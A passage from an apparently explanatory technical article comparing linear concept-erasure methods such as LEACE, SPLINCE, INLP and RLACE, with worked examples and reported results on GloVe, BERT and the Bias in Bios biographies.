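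Even with LEACE, the losses are very high. Predicting tokens from their frequencies alone gives 2.90 bits per byte on the LLaMA text and 2.66 on the Pythia text. Three of the four Pythia models did worse than this baseline after LEACE. Making the smallest change at each layer evidently does not guarantee a small effect on the output once the changes pass through dozens of layers.

### When the landing place matters

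A linear layer can make the same predictions after an oblique projection as after an orthogonal one if the two projections have the same null space. Let P and Q be projections with the same null space. Since x − Qx lies in that null space, P(x − Qx) = 0, so Px = PQx. A linear predictor with weights A on Px therefore gives the same output as one with weights AP on Qx, and the same holds with P and Q swapped.

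*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* proves that retraining the last linear layer after erasure, without regularisation, gives the same predictions for every eraser with the same null space. Regularisation can make the predictions differ because it penalises large weights, and the same prediction may require larger weights after one erasure than after another. Where the eraser moves the vectors also matters if the later layers stay fixed, as they did in concept scrubbing, because those layers were trained on the original vectors and cannot adapt to the changed ones.

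Kiepura and colleagues tested an erasure that deletes 32 directions. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each document vector as a combination of a few learned directions. From all the learned directions, they selected 32 that were likely to carry information about language or source, then used LEACE to erase the documents' coordinates along them.

On the Swiss corpus in three languages, LEACE lowered a linear classifier's score for identifying the language from 0.999 to 0.616, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The score was also 0.616 after an orthogonal projection that deleted the same subspace. With either eraser, retrieval placed the right document among the top ten results 91.4% of the time. The proof about linear layers does not explain this match, because retrieval compares the erased vectors directly. Where each eraser moved the vectors apparently made little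 difference to retrieval.

The choice of subspace mattered a great deal. Orthogonally deleting the 32 selected directions themselves left the score at 0.998. To stop the remaining vectors from predicting the coordinate x·v, an eraser has to delete Σ_XXv, the covariance of X with that coordinate, which generally points in a different direction from v.

### Vectors that grow

An orthogonal projection never lengthens a centred vector, but an oblique one can. In the four-point example, LEACE sends (1, 0) to (1, 1), which is about 41% longer. The average squared length still falls, from 3 to 2, and LEACE never increases the variance of any coordinate on the data used to fit it. But individual vectors can grow, especially if they are unlike that data. For example, the same map would send (10, 0) to (10, 10). Such growth can compound if a model applies an oblique map at every layer.

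*LEACE* remedies this by moving the map towards the orthogonal projection. It replaces the LEACE matrix P with αP + (1 − α)Q, where Q is the matrix of the orthogonal projection and α is between 0 and 1. Both P and Q send Σ_XZ to zero, so the mixture does too. The mixture is also a projection with the same null space, because PQ = P and QP = Q. Guardedness and edit rank are therefore unaffected, but the mean squared change is larger than with LEACE alone.

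### SPLINCE: keeping the task label

The choice of where the vectors land can also serve a particular task. Suppose an employer wants to remove gender from biographies but still predict occupation from them. If the two are correlated, deleting the gender direction also changes how the vectors covary with occupation. The SPLICE eraser from *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* prevents that change. It is named SPLINCE in the published version, for "simultaneous projection for linear concept removal and covariance preservation".

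Let Y be the task label. SPLINCE makes the smallest mean squared change that satisfies two conditions:

PΣ_XZ = 0 and PΣ_XY = Σ_XY.

Like LEACE, it works in whitened space. It maps the columns of WΣ_XZ to zero and keeps the columns of WΣ_XY, and everything perpendicular to both sets, unchanged. The edit rank is still r.

The four points illustrate this if we give them a task label that is +1 for (1, 2) and −1 for the other three. The label's covariance with the representation is (0.5, 1). SPLINCE must send (0, 1) to zero and leave (0.5, 1) unchanged, and the only linear map that does both sends (x_1, x_2) to (x_1, 2x_1).

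| Eraser | Where (x_1, x_2) lands | Mean squared change | Covariance with the task label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Projection, SAL | (x_1, 0) | 2 | (0.5, 0) |
| LEACE | (x_1, x_1) | 1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| SPLINCE | (x_1, 2x_1) | 2 | (0.5, 1) |

SPLINCE preserves the covariance with the task exactly, but here it moves the points twice as much as LEACE on average. This movement grows steeply as the task direction approaches the concept direction. If the covariance with the task were (0.1, 1), SPLINCE would have to send (1, 0) to (1, 10). If the two directions were parallel, no map could both erase the concept and preserve the covariance with the task.

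The paper reports that SPLINCE removed the protected attribute with less damage to the main task than other erasers did on the *Bias in Bios* biographies and on Winobias, which tests whether a system links pronouns to occupations by stereotype. But the retraining result implies that a linear layer retrained without regularisation on the erased vectors will predict occupation equally well after LEACE, SAL or SPLINCE, so SPLINCE has no such advantage in that setting.

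### Oracle LEACE: erasing without losing a dimension

The proof that an eraser must remove at least rank(Σ_XZ) directions assumes that the eraser applies the same affine map to every input. An eraser that sees each input's label doesn't need to remove any directions, because it can make the class means equal by shifting all the inputs in each class by the same vector.

EleutherAI derives the best eraser of this kind, oracle LEACE:

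X′ = X + Σ_XZΣ_ZZ⁺(E[Z] − Z),

where Σ_ZZ is the covariance matrix of the labels. The formula amounts to regressing X on Z, keeping the residuals, and adding back the overall mean. For one-hot labels, the regression predicts each class's mean, so every input in class j moves by μ − μ_j. With two equally common classes, each class moves half the difference between the means towards the other. As with LEACE, the change is the smallest possible under every inner-product norm, and for the same reason, since each coordinate is a separate projection problem.

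Suppose a representation is a single number, with values 0, 0 and 3 for class A and 0, 0 and −3 for class B, so the means are 1 and −1. An affine eraser that doesn't use the labels has to send every input to the same number, which destroys the representation. Oracle LEACE subtracts 1 from class A, giving −1, −1 and 2, and adds 1 to class B, giving 1, 1 and −2. Both means are now zero, and the values still vary.

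The labels do not always help, however. In the four-point dataset, z is exactly x_2 − x_1, so the vectors determine the label linearly. Oracle LEACE therefore moves each point to where ordinary LEACE moves it, and all the points end up on one line.

Shifting by label has the serious drawback that it can expose the labels to nonlinear predictors. In the single-number example, an input of 0 could belong to either class before the edit. Afterwards, −1 and 2 occur only in class A, and 1 and −2 only in class B, so a nonlinear predictor can identify every label, even though no linear predictor beats a constant guess under a convex loss.

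In EleutherAI's preliminary experiments, deep networks trained from scratch on the edited data often extracted the concept better than networks trained on the original data. EleutherAI recommends against training networks on such data and suspects the method is most useful for frozen models, which cannot adapt to the traces the shift leaves. Ordinary LEACE cannot add information this way, because it computes the new vector from the old one without using the label.

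## Why iterative nullspace projection removes more

Mean Projection, SAL and LEACE use class means or covariances to calculate which subspace to delete. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) instead trains a new classifier in each round and deletes the direction it uses. The direction that best predicts a concept is usually not the one along which the class means differ, so each round leaves part of that difference and INLP needs more rounds to remove it.

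### The loop and its count

For a binary concept, INLP has four steps.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the concept. Its weights form a vector w.
2. Project out w by replacing each x with x − (x·w)w/‖w‖².
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors and project out its weights as well.
4. Repeat step 3 for a set number of rounds, or until a new classifier does no better than the majority guess.

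Each round removes exactly one new direction. Ravfogel and colleagues proved this in 2020 for classifiers that start from zero weights and minimise a convex loss by gradient descent. Every training step adds multiples of the inputs to the weights. The projected inputs have no component along the earlier weight vectors, so the new weights have none either. All the weight vectors are therefore perpendicular to each other, and n rounds give an edit rank of n.

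With k classes, the classifier usually has one weight vector per class, and INLP removes the span of all of them. Each round can therefore remove up to k directions, and n rounds can remove up to nk. In a least-squares regression on one-hot labels, the k weight vectors sum to zero because the columns of Σ_XZ do, so a round removes at most k − 1 directions. With a separate classifier for each class against the rest, the weight vectors need not sum to zero, so a single round can exceed the k − 1 bound.

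Published counts of the directions INLP removes are often the number of rounds times the number of labels, nk, which is an upper limit on the edit rank and not a measured rank. In one experiment, Elazar and colleagues report removing 820 directions (20 rounds times 41 labels) from BERT vectors, which have only 768 dimensions. Their count of 738 for grammatical relations is likewise 18 rounds times 41 labels.

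### The best predictor is the wrong direction to delete

Suppose the classifier is a least-squares regression on a binary label. Let δ be the difference between the class means. The regression weights are proportional to Σ_XX⁻¹δ, and projecting them out changes the difference between the means to

δ − [(δ·w) / ‖w‖²] w.

This is zero only if w is parallel to δ. Ravfogel and colleagues used the same comparison in 2022 to prove that one round of INLP with least squares does not generally give the best projection of edit rank one, which is the one that deletes the covariance between the representation and the label.

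Multiplying by Σ_XX⁻¹ gives more weight to directions in which the data vary little. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 9 and 0.5, and the class means differ by 3 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. The regression weights are then proportional to 3/9 and 1/0.5, or 0.33 and 2. The regression relies mostly on the second coordinate because the classes overlap less there, although their means are further apart in the first. Projecting out the direction of these weights leaves 88% of the distance between the means.

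The four points that served to compare LEACE with Mean Projection show what happens next. There δ = (0, 2), and the regression weights are (−1, 1). The regression predicts x_2 − x_1, which is exactly the label, so it explains all of the label's variance. Projecting out (−1, 1) replaces both coordinates with their average:

| Original point | Label | After round one | After round two |
|---|---|---|---|
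| (1, 2) | +1 | (1.5, 1.5) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| (−1, 0) | +1 | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1.5, −1.5) | (0, 0) |

After round one, the class means are (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), and a new regression explains 20% of the label's variance. Its weights point along (1, 1), the only dimension left, so round two removes all the remaining data. Removing only the second coordinate at the start would have prevented any linear prediction of the label while deleting just one direction.

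An accuracy check could also have stopped INLP too early. After round one, classifying by the sign of the regression's prediction gets two of the four points right, no better than guessing. But the regression's squared error is still 20% lower than the best constant prediction's, so the label is not linearly guarded.

### How many rounds least squares needs

The principal components of the data are perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated. For a binary concept, if Σ_XX is invertible, the number of rounds that INLP with exact least squares needs equals the number of different variances among the components along which the class means differ.

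To see why, let w be the weights in some round. The regression is optimal within the remaining subspace, so, up to scale, Σ_XXw equals δ plus some combination of the directions already removed. Multiplying by Σ_XX⁻¹ shows that w is Σ_XX⁻¹δ plus Σ_XX⁻¹ times that combination. It follows by induction that after m rounds the removed directions span

Σ_XX⁻¹δ, Σ_XX⁻²δ, …, Σ_XX⁻ᵐδ.

INLP has made the class means equal once this span contains δ. Along a principal component with variance λ, multiplying by Σ_XX⁻¹ means dividing by λ. So δ is in the span if there are numbers c_1, …, c_m such that

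c_1/λ + c_2/λ² + … + c_m/λᵐ = 1

for every variance λ on the list. This is a polynomial equation of degree m in 1/λ, which at most m values can satisfy, and a suitable choice of the numbers satisfies it for any m given variances. The smallest possible m is therefore the number of different variances.

In the four-point example, δ has a part along both principal components, and their variances differ, so INLP needs two rounds. In vectors from a real language model, almost all the variances differ, and the class means differ at least slightly along every component. Exact INLP would therefore continue until it had deleted the whole space. In practice it ends sooner, either because researchers set the number of rounds or the remaining difference becomes too small for a classifier to use on new data. One round is enough if all the variances are equal, as they are after whitening, so the number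 of rounds depends on the coordinates as well as the concept.

### A loop that does reach the bound

INLP reaches the minimum with a different choice of direction. Partial least squares, a regression method, finds the unit direction along which the data covary most with the label. With centred data and a binary label, that direction is δ. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that INLP with this objective finds the optimal projection in one round, with the same result as Mean Projection.

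The argument extends to k classes. In each round, partial least squares finds the leading singular vector of the cross-covariance matrix, and INLP projects that direction out, so the next singular vector becomes the leading one. After r = rank(Σ_XZ) rounds, the cross-covariance is zero and INLP has removed the same directions as full-rank SAL, so repetition is not what makes INLP remove more directions than necessary.

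Ravfogel and colleagues compared the two methods in the original INLP paper. They correctly observed that partial least squares maximises covariance and is "thus less suited to classification". But partial least squares is better at finding the directions to delete, because linear guardedness depends only on covariance.

### Support vector machines and the points near the boundary

Most of the INLP experiments used support vector machines (SVMs), not least squares. An SVM finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two classes. If a plane can separate the classes, only the points next to the gap determine the boundary's direction. Haghighatkhah and colleagues point out that moving the points that lie further inside each class would change neither the boundary nor what INLP deletes, though it could greatly change what a classifier can predict afterwards.

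For example, suppose class A has one point at (1, 0), eight at (3, 4) and one at (5, 8). Class B has the same points with the signs reversed. The points nearest the other class are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the SVM's weights point along the first coordinate. After INLP removes that coordinate, the second coordinate still separates 18 of the 20 points. The other two now coincide, so a classifier gets one of them right and reaches 95% accuracy.

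The difference between the class means is (6, 8). Projecting it out moves eight points of each class to zero and places the other two at equal distances on either side. The two classes then have identical distributions, so no classifier of any kind can do better than 50%.

Removing the SVM's direction does make perfect linear classification impossible. Haghighatkhah, Meulemans and colleagues (2021) prove that a projection has this effect exactly when some line parallel to the removed direction passes through the convex hulls of both classes. A class's convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains all its points. The SVM's direction is parallel to the line joining the closest points of the two hulls, so such a line always exists. But a linear classifier may still make only one error after the projection, as with the 20 points above.

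### Gender in word vectors

In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe, which represents each word as a vector of 300 numbers. They measured how far each of the 150,000 most common words lay along the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". They labelled the 7,500 words at one extreme as male and the 7,500 at the other as female, and added 7,500 neutral words. They ran INLP on these three labels for 35 rounds, each of which could remove up to three directions, for a maximum of 105.

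A linear classifier's accuracy in telling male from female words fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. Linear accuracy was 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP, compared with 80.7% after removing ten directions chosen by hand, such as the difference between "woman" and "man". The researchers concluded that the vectors encode gender in many subtle ways that people would find hard to imagine.

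The way the labels were made suggests a simpler explanation. Let v be the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". The label of a word with vector x depends on x·v, so a classifier with weights v separates the male and female words perfectly, and an early round of INLP probably removes a direction close to v. But the other coordinates are correlated with x·v. If the vectors have a roughly elliptical distribution, the class means differ along Σ_XXv, not v. Removing v then leaves much of the difference between the means in place, even if gender were only a position along one line.

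Haghighatkhah and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mean Projection. With two classes, removing one direction lowered linear accuracy to 50.6%, while INLP needed 14 rounds to reach 50.51%. With three classes, removing two directions lowered it to about 34%, and INLP reached 34.9% after 12 rounds. The number of rounds varies with the set-up. Ravfogel and colleagues found in 2022 that accuracy was still above the majority rate after INLP had removed 20 directions from GloVe vectors.

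Removing the additional directions did not hide gender from nonlinear classifiers either. A neural network predicted gender with 81.6% accuracy after Mean Projection and 85.0% after 35 rounds of INLP. INLP also changed the vectors more, replacing 43 of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 randomly chosen words, compared with 8 for Mean Projection.

### Random directions with the same side effects

INLP did seem to have one advantage over Mean Projection on SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people have rated for similarity. INLP raised the correlation between these ratings and the similarity of the GloVe vectors from 0.373 to 0.489, while Mean Projection hardly changed it. Ravfogel and colleagues suggested that the vectors might have a large gender component that people ignore when they judge similarity. If so, INLP's additional rounds might be removing gender that Mean Projection misses.

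Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that most of the increase came between rounds 8 and 14, when linear accuracy was already close to the majority rate. They then replaced the later rounds of INLP with random projections, drawing directions from the span of the data and favoring those along which the vectors vary most. They repeated this 500 times.

| Edit | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
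| None | 0.373 |
| 35 rounds of INLP | 0.489 |
| 8 rounds of INLP, then 27 random projections | 0.486 |
| Mean Projection, then 34 random projections | 0.478 |
| 35 random projections | 0.447 |

The averages for the two mixed procedures are within about one standard deviation of INLP's result. Random projections alone produce nearly two thirds of INLP's gain. Removing gender first appears to help somewhat, but after that, random directions work about as well as the ones INLP learns.

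A test of stereotypes gave a similar result. It measures whether male names lie closer than female names to words for careers, mathematics or science, with zero meaning no association. On the three versions, INLP scored 0.008, 0.084 and −0.310, and Mean Projection scored 0.173, 0.191 and 0.110. INLP was nearer to zero on the first two but reversed the stereotype on the third. Adding random projections after Mean Projection gave an average score about the same as INLP's on the first version, slightly higher on the second and nearly zero on the third. Random projections alone tended to strengthen the associations slightly, so gender had to be removed first.

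### Gender within each profession

INLP's largest counts for gender come from the *Bias in Bios* biographies, where Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers on BERT vectors. They wanted gender to be unpredictable within each profession, which is stricter than guarding it overall, because gender can be unpredictable across all biographies but still predictable among nurses. They therefore trained each classifier on biographies from one randomly chosen profession.

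The k − 1 bound still gives a much lower number of directions. Within each profession, the average vectors of women and men differ along one direction. With 28 professions, removing at most 28 directions makes the two averages equal in every profession. Haghighatkhah and colleagues did this by applying one mean projection per profession.

The results on BERT vectors were close. A classifier predicted professions with 75.2% accuracy after the mean projections and 74.7% after INLP. The overall gap between women's and men's rates of correct classification was 0.083 with mean projections and 0.065 with INLP, so INLP was slightly fairer. With FastText, another text representation, mean projections did better on both measures.

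### Part of speech in BERT

In their amnesic probing experiments, Elazar and colleagues used INLP to erase six properties from BERT's last layer, where word prediction was about 94% accurate before erasure. Besides the control with random directions, they tested the effect of giving the correct labels back. They extended each erased vector with a short vector encoding its label, then retrained the word-prediction layer. If losing the property were the only cause of the drop in accuracy, accuracy should recover.

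| Property | k − 1 | Directions reported for INLP | Accuracy after INLP | After random removal | With labels restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 40 | 738 | 7.05% | 12.31% | 73.78% |
| Fine part of speech | 44 | 585 | 12.31% | 56.47% | 92.68% |
| Coarse part of speech | 11 | 264 | 61.92% | 89.65% | 97.26% |
| Named entities | 18 | 133 | 83.14% | 92.56% | 96.06% |
| Phrase start | 1 | 36 | 94.21% | 93.75% | 96.96% |
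| Phrase end | 1 | 22 | 94.32% | 93.86% | 96.93% |

Accuracy did not recover for grammatical relations, so INLP must have removed other useful information. Elazar and colleagues attributed this partly to the large number of directions it removed. Retraining with the labels raises accuracy by 3 to 4 points even without erasure, which explains why some restored accuracies exceed 94%.

The part-of-speech experiment in *LEACE* tested where BERT uses this property by erasing it at one layer at a time and letting the later layers process the changed vectors. It compared 20 rounds of INLP, which removed 360 directions by the paper's count, with LEACE, which removed 17. INLP damaged word prediction most at layer 6, while the damage from LEACE was mild up to layer 8 and greatest at layer 11. The random control removed 18 directions, which is a fair comparison for LEACE but far too few for INLP. The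 INLP peak at layer 6 could therefore come from deleting hundreds of directions that later layers need, whatever they encode.

### Amnesic probing with fewer directions

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, ran the full procedure with all three erasers on the three properties for which the original data were available. INLP was still popular, with 125 citations since 2024, by their count, in papers that mentioned neither alternative. The table gives word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.12% before erasure. Each random control removed as many directions as they counted for the eraser above it.

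| Edit | Grammatical relations | Fine part of speech | Coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.74% | 14.60% | 72.95% |
| Random control (779, 765 and 240 directions) | 4.67% | 4.86% | 90.21% |
| Mean Projection | 79.49% | 65.39% | 86.87% |
| Random control (41, 45 and 12) | 93.98% | 93.85% | 94.05% |
| LEACE | 86.82% | 70.96% | 90.18% |
| Random control (41, 45 and 12) | 93.71% | 94.01% | 93.95% |

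With Mean Projection and LEACE, erasing the property always did more damage than erasing random directions, which had almost no effect. BERT therefore relies on all three properties, but much less than the INLP results implied. Erasing coarse part of speech lowered performance by 21 points with INLP, 7 with Mean Projection and 4 with LEACE.

For two of the properties, random removal did more damage than INLP. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that in those cases INLP cannot establish a causal link between the property and the model's behaviour. But the random controls were probably much harsher than the edits they were meant to match. Removing 779 random directions deletes all 768 dimensions, and removing 765 leaves three. INLP removed fewer dimensions because its weight vectors overlapped or fell outside the space that the data occupy. The test vectors spanned 739 dimensions before the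 edit, and INLP removed only 629 of these for grammatical relations and 617 for fine part of speech, leaving more than 100 in each case. These rank measurements are rough, since Mean Projection appears to raise the rank by 17 in one case, which no projection can do, but the difference between INLP and the random controls is far too large for rounding errors to explain.

The scores fit this explanation. Random removal gave the same accuracy, 4.67%, in all three experiments where the count exceeded 768, including one by Elazar and colleagues. This is presumably the model's accuracy with no information about the input. The explanation would also account for the failure to replicate the original result for fine part of speech. Elazar and colleagues ran 13 rounds, so their control removed 585 random directions and left 183. The new study needed 17 rounds, and its control left only three. Dobrzeniecka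 and colleagues attribute the additional rounds to random factors such as the classifiers' initial weights. The coarse part-of-speech test does not have this problem, and INLP did more damage than its control on that test in both studies.

Restoring the correct labels also brought accuracy back to a higher level after the smaller edits. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered to 87.06% after INLP, 96.75% after Mean Projection and 96.58% after LEACE. For coarse part of speech, where INLP had removed far fewer directions, accuracy recovered to between 96.5% and 97% after all three methods.

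INLP hid two of the properties slightly better. After INLP, a linear classifier identified grammatical relations with 9.73% accuracy, below the majority rate of 11.44%. After Mean Projection or LEACE, accuracy was 14.33%, and fine part of speech showed a similar pattern. The guarantee for these two erasers covers convex losses on the data used to fit them, not accuracy on new data, so it allows accuracy slightly above the majority rate. For coarse part of speech the order was reversed, with accuracy about 2 points above the majority rate after INLP and below it after the other two. These results come from single runs, although the researchers report similar outcomes from repeating some of them.

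## Adversarial erasure and the rank set in advance

INLP deletes the direction a classifier has just used, then trains another classifier to see what is left. In 2022, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure (RLACE), which instead searches for the projection that makes the best new linear predictor perform as poorly as possible. The search runs at a fixed rank, so the user decides in advance how many directions to remove.

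### A projection against the best predictor

RLACE treats erasure as a game with two players. One chooses P, an orthogonal projection that removes exactly K directions. The other sees the projected vectors and chooses the weights θ of a linear predictor. The first player wants the predictor's loss to be high and the second wants it to be low:

max_P min_θ Σ_n ℓ(y_n, θᵀPx_n),

where y_n is the label of input n and ℓ is the loss. The capital K has nothing to do with k, the number of classes. Because the predictor moves second, P has to hold up against every linear predictor.

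*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes INLP as a "hard sequential counterpart" of this kind of game. INLP also uses a trained predictor to choose what to remove, but it never restores a direction it has removed, whereas RLACE can rotate its whole projection at every step.

The four points used to compare LEACE with Mean Projection also show how the game works for K = 1. Their labels are +1 or −1, so a predictor that always returns zero has a total squared error of 4. The table gives the lowest error a linear predictor can reach after each edit.

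| Direction removed | Lowest squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 2 |
| (−1, 1), the regression weights | 3.2 |
| (0, 1), the difference between class means | 4 |

Removing the regression weights, as INLP does in its first round, hurts the predictor a lot but not as much as possible.

Ravfogel and colleagues solved the game exactly for linear regression with K = 1. Let X be the matrix with one representation per row, and y the column of labels. The best projection removes the direction Xᵀy:

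P = I − (Xᵀy yᵀX) / (yᵀXXᵀy).

If the data are centred, Xᵀy is the number of inputs times the covariance between the representation and the label. For a binary concept, this vector is parallel to the difference between the class means, so the solution is Mean Projection.

The predictor can always choose θ = 0, so no projection can push the squared error beyond ‖y‖². With the projection above, PXᵀy = 0, so the derivative of the error is zero at θ = 0. Because squared error is convex, θ = 0 minimizes it, and the minimum is ‖y‖², the largest value any projection can force.

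The upper bound does not depend on K. Removing one direction already raises the error to its maximum, so removing more cannot raise it further.

### The Fantope and the alternating updates

For classification, Ravfogel and colleagues used logistic loss, the two-class version of cross-entropy, and found no formula for the best projection. They turned to gradient methods, which change P in small steps, but these steps take P out of the set of projections. For instance, averaging the projections onto the first and second axes of a plane gives a matrix that halves every vector, and this matrix is not a projection.

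They addressed this by letting P be a weighted average of projections during training. An orthogonal projection that removes K of d directions has K eigenvalues equal to 0 and d − K equal to 1. The relaxed problem allows any symmetric matrix whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to d − K. This set, called a Fantope, is the smallest convex set that contains all orthogonal projections of rank d − K.

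Training alternates between two updates:

1. Change θ by a gradient step that lowers the loss.
2. Change P by a gradient step that raises the loss, then replace it with the nearest matrix in the Fantope.

To find the nearest matrix, the algorithm subtracts the same number from every eigenvalue and clips the results to the range from 0 to 1. It chooses the number so that the clipped values add up to d − K. Suppose d = 3 and K = 1, and a gradient step has produced eigenvalues of 1.3, 0.9 and 0.2. Subtracting 0.05 and clipping gives 1, 0.85 and 0.15, which add up to 2. When training ends, the algorithm rounds the K smallest eigenvalues to 0 and the others to 1.

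The researchers ran 50,000 such iterations on word vectors. After every 1,000 batches, they froze P, trained a classifier to convergence and recorded its loss. They kept the P with the highest loss, so the result did not depend on where training stopped. In one check, the eigenvalues were already close to 0 or 1, so rounding them changed little.

Training is still not guaranteed to find the best projection. Some methods provably approach the solution of a convex–concave game, in which the loss is convex in one player's choice and concave in the other's. In a correction, Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledged that their relaxed game is not convex–concave. The loss is convex in θ, but for a fixed θ it is also convex in P, because P enters through the linear expression θᵀPx. The player choosing P is therefore maximising a convex function, and gradient steps can get stuck at a local maximum.

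If a matrix P in the Fantope only shrinks a direction, the predictor can undo the change with a larger weight, so at full convergence only an eigenvalue of exactly zero hides anything. Shrinking a direction presumably helps during training because the predictor takes only one small step at a time and doesn't fully compensate.

Fabien, a researcher at SaferAI who used RLACE to look for gender directions in language models, reported that repeated runs gave different results. This is probably because the optimisation failed, not because gender has several equally good directions. The equivalence proved in *LEACE* implies that, if the predictor has a constant term, its cross-entropy reaches the maximum exactly when the class means are equal. For a binary concept whose means differ, only one orthogonal projection of edit rank one makes them equal. Mean Projection therefore also solves the logistic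 game, and it finds the direction exactly by subtracting one class mean from the other, while RLACE takes thousands of gradient steps to approximate it.

### What K does and does not reveal

RLACE removes K directions, where the user chooses K in advance. It does not determine how many directions a concept needs, and it will remove 100 from a binary concept if K is set to 100. A successful run shows only that removing some set of K directions is enough. Setting K = 1 for gender showed that one direction is enough, because classifiers then did no better than guessing the majority class.

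Let r be the rank of the cross-covariance matrix, as before. If K is smaller than r, the class means cannot all become equal, and a linear predictor can still use the remaining differences. If K is larger than r, any projection that removes the r necessary directions maximizes the loss, whatever else it removes. The starting point and the randomness of training then determine which other K − r directions it removes.

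### One direction in word vectors and photographs

Ravfogel and colleagues tried every K from 1 to 20 on GloVe word vectors. At K = 1, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words fell from 100% to almost 50%, and it stayed there for every larger K. INLP had still not reduced accuracy to the majority rate after removing 20 directions.

They also tested an older method, which takes the vector differences between ten pairs of words, such as "woman" and "man", and finds their main directions of variation. Removing up to ten of these directions had no significant effect on the classifier, evidently because the hand-picked words had not led to the direction that mattered.

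Removing the single RLACE direction also weakened stereotyped associations more than removing the first INLP direction did. On the mathematics version of the name-association test, the score was 1.57 before erasure, 1.10 after one round of INLP and 0.80 after RLACE. The ordering was the same on the career and science versions. The vectors otherwise changed little. Of 15 randomly chosen words, 13 kept the same three nearest neighbours after RLACE, and the correlation with human ratings of word similarity fell from 0.399 to 0.392.

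The researchers then applied RLACE to the pixels of face photographs, which shows what a removed direction contains. They shrank the photographs to 50 by 50 grey pixels, or 2,500 numbers each, and erased six attributes, including glasses, smiles and beards. For every attribute, removing one direction brought a linear classifier's accuracy to within one percentage point of the majority rate. Erasing smiles blurred the area around the mouth. Erasing glasses put a dark smudge like sunglasses on every face, even those without glasses. A projection gives all inputs the same value along the removed direction, and that value need not look like the absence of the attribute.

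### Extra rank on the biographies

The fullest comparison uses the *Bias in Bios* biographies. Ravfogel and colleagues took vectors from a frozen BERT model and from a version they had fine-tuned to predict professions. They compressed the vectors to 300 dimensions, erased gender, and retrained the final linear layer that predicts the profession. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Edit | Gender, frozen | Profession, frozen | Gender, fine-tuned | Profession, fine-tuned |
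|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.32 | 79.14 | 96.89 | 85.12 |
| RLACE, 1 direction | 52.48 | 78.86 | 54.59 | 85.09 |
| RLACE, 100 directions | 52.77 | 77.28 | 54.33 | 85.04 |
| INLP, 1 direction | 98.98 | 79.09 | 93.52 | 85.12 |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.21 | 71.94 | 53.04 | 84.98 |
| Majority guess | 53.52 | 30.0 | 53.52 | 30.0 |

With RLACE, removing the other 99 directions produced no further erasure. It lowered profession accuracy by 1.6 points on the frozen model and by 0.05 points on the fine-tuned model, where the drop was smaller than the variation between runs. Fine-tuning probably concentrates the information about professions in a few directions, since the last layer has to distinguish only 28 classes, and most of the 100 deleted directions can then lie outside those few.

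In the frozen model, INLP and RLACE both removed 100 directions, but INLP lowered profession accuracy by 7.2 points and RLACE by 1.9, so rank alone does not explain the damage INLP does. A likely reason for the difference is that INLP picks each direction because it helps to predict gender, and in this dataset many clues to gender are also clues to profession. Once the class means are equal, RLACE no longer selects directions by how well they predict gender, so its surplus directions may be less useful for predicting profession.

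Removing more directions slightly narrowed the gap between the rates at which the classifier recognised men's and women's professions. On the frozen model, the average gap across professions was 0.145 before erasure. It fell to 0.109 with one RLACE direction, 0.102 with a hundred, and 0.099 with a hundred INLP directions. Most of RLACE's improvement therefore came from its first direction. On the fine-tuned model, erasure made little difference, reducing the gap from 0.123 to between 0.113 and 0.122.

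The researchers also tried a more common adversarial method, in which BERT itself learns to predict professions while making gender hard for a classifier trained alongside it to predict. That classifier ended up with close to chance accuracy. But new classifiers trained on the finished vectors predicted gender with more than 99% accuracy, higher than for the model fine-tuned without an adversary. Making one trained adversary fail is evidently a much weaker condition than equalising the class means.

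### Accuracy against distance moved

*LEACE* repeats the biography experiment with RLACE and INLP at ranks of 1, 4, 8, 16, 32, 50, 64 and 100, and plots gender prediction accuracy against the mean squared distance that each edit moves the vectors. LEACE is plotted as a single point, at rank one. It was the only method to reduce gender prediction to chance with a small edit, though RLACE, unlike INLP, came close. LEACE was also about a hundred times faster, because it needs no training loop.

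Both RLACE and INLP move the points further from their original vectors as the rank increases. When an orthogonal projection of centred data removes an additional perpendicular direction, the mean squared change grows by the variance along that direction. The extra change is worthwhile if the direction still separates the class means. For a binary concept only one direction does, and the first direction RLACE removes is already close to it.

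If the direction RLACE removes is at an angle φ to the difference between the class means, a fraction sin φ of that difference remains, so an error of five degrees leaves about 9%. A classifier can exploit even a small remainder if the vectors vary little in that direction. *LEACE* reports that the RLACE solution was very close to its own, although RLACE searches only among orthogonal projections.

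LEACE's effect on fairness depended on whether the researchers retrained the profession classifier. With the original classifier, the gap between men's and women's rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084, and profession accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. Retraining on the erased vectors raised accuracy to 78.1% but also raised the gap to 0.158, about a fifth below its original value. RLACE achieved a similar reduction, about a quarter, with a retrained layer. Differences between erasers in fairness tables may therefore reflect whether the classifier was retrained as much as how the concept was erased.

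A plot of accuracy against distance still mixes two effects, since a higher-rank edit could lower accuracy just by deleting more of the data. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) separates them by comparing LEACE with random projections of rank one, and 20-direction INLP with random projections of rank 20. It also divides each squared distance by the data's total variance so that results from different models are comparable.

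### One direction in GPT-2

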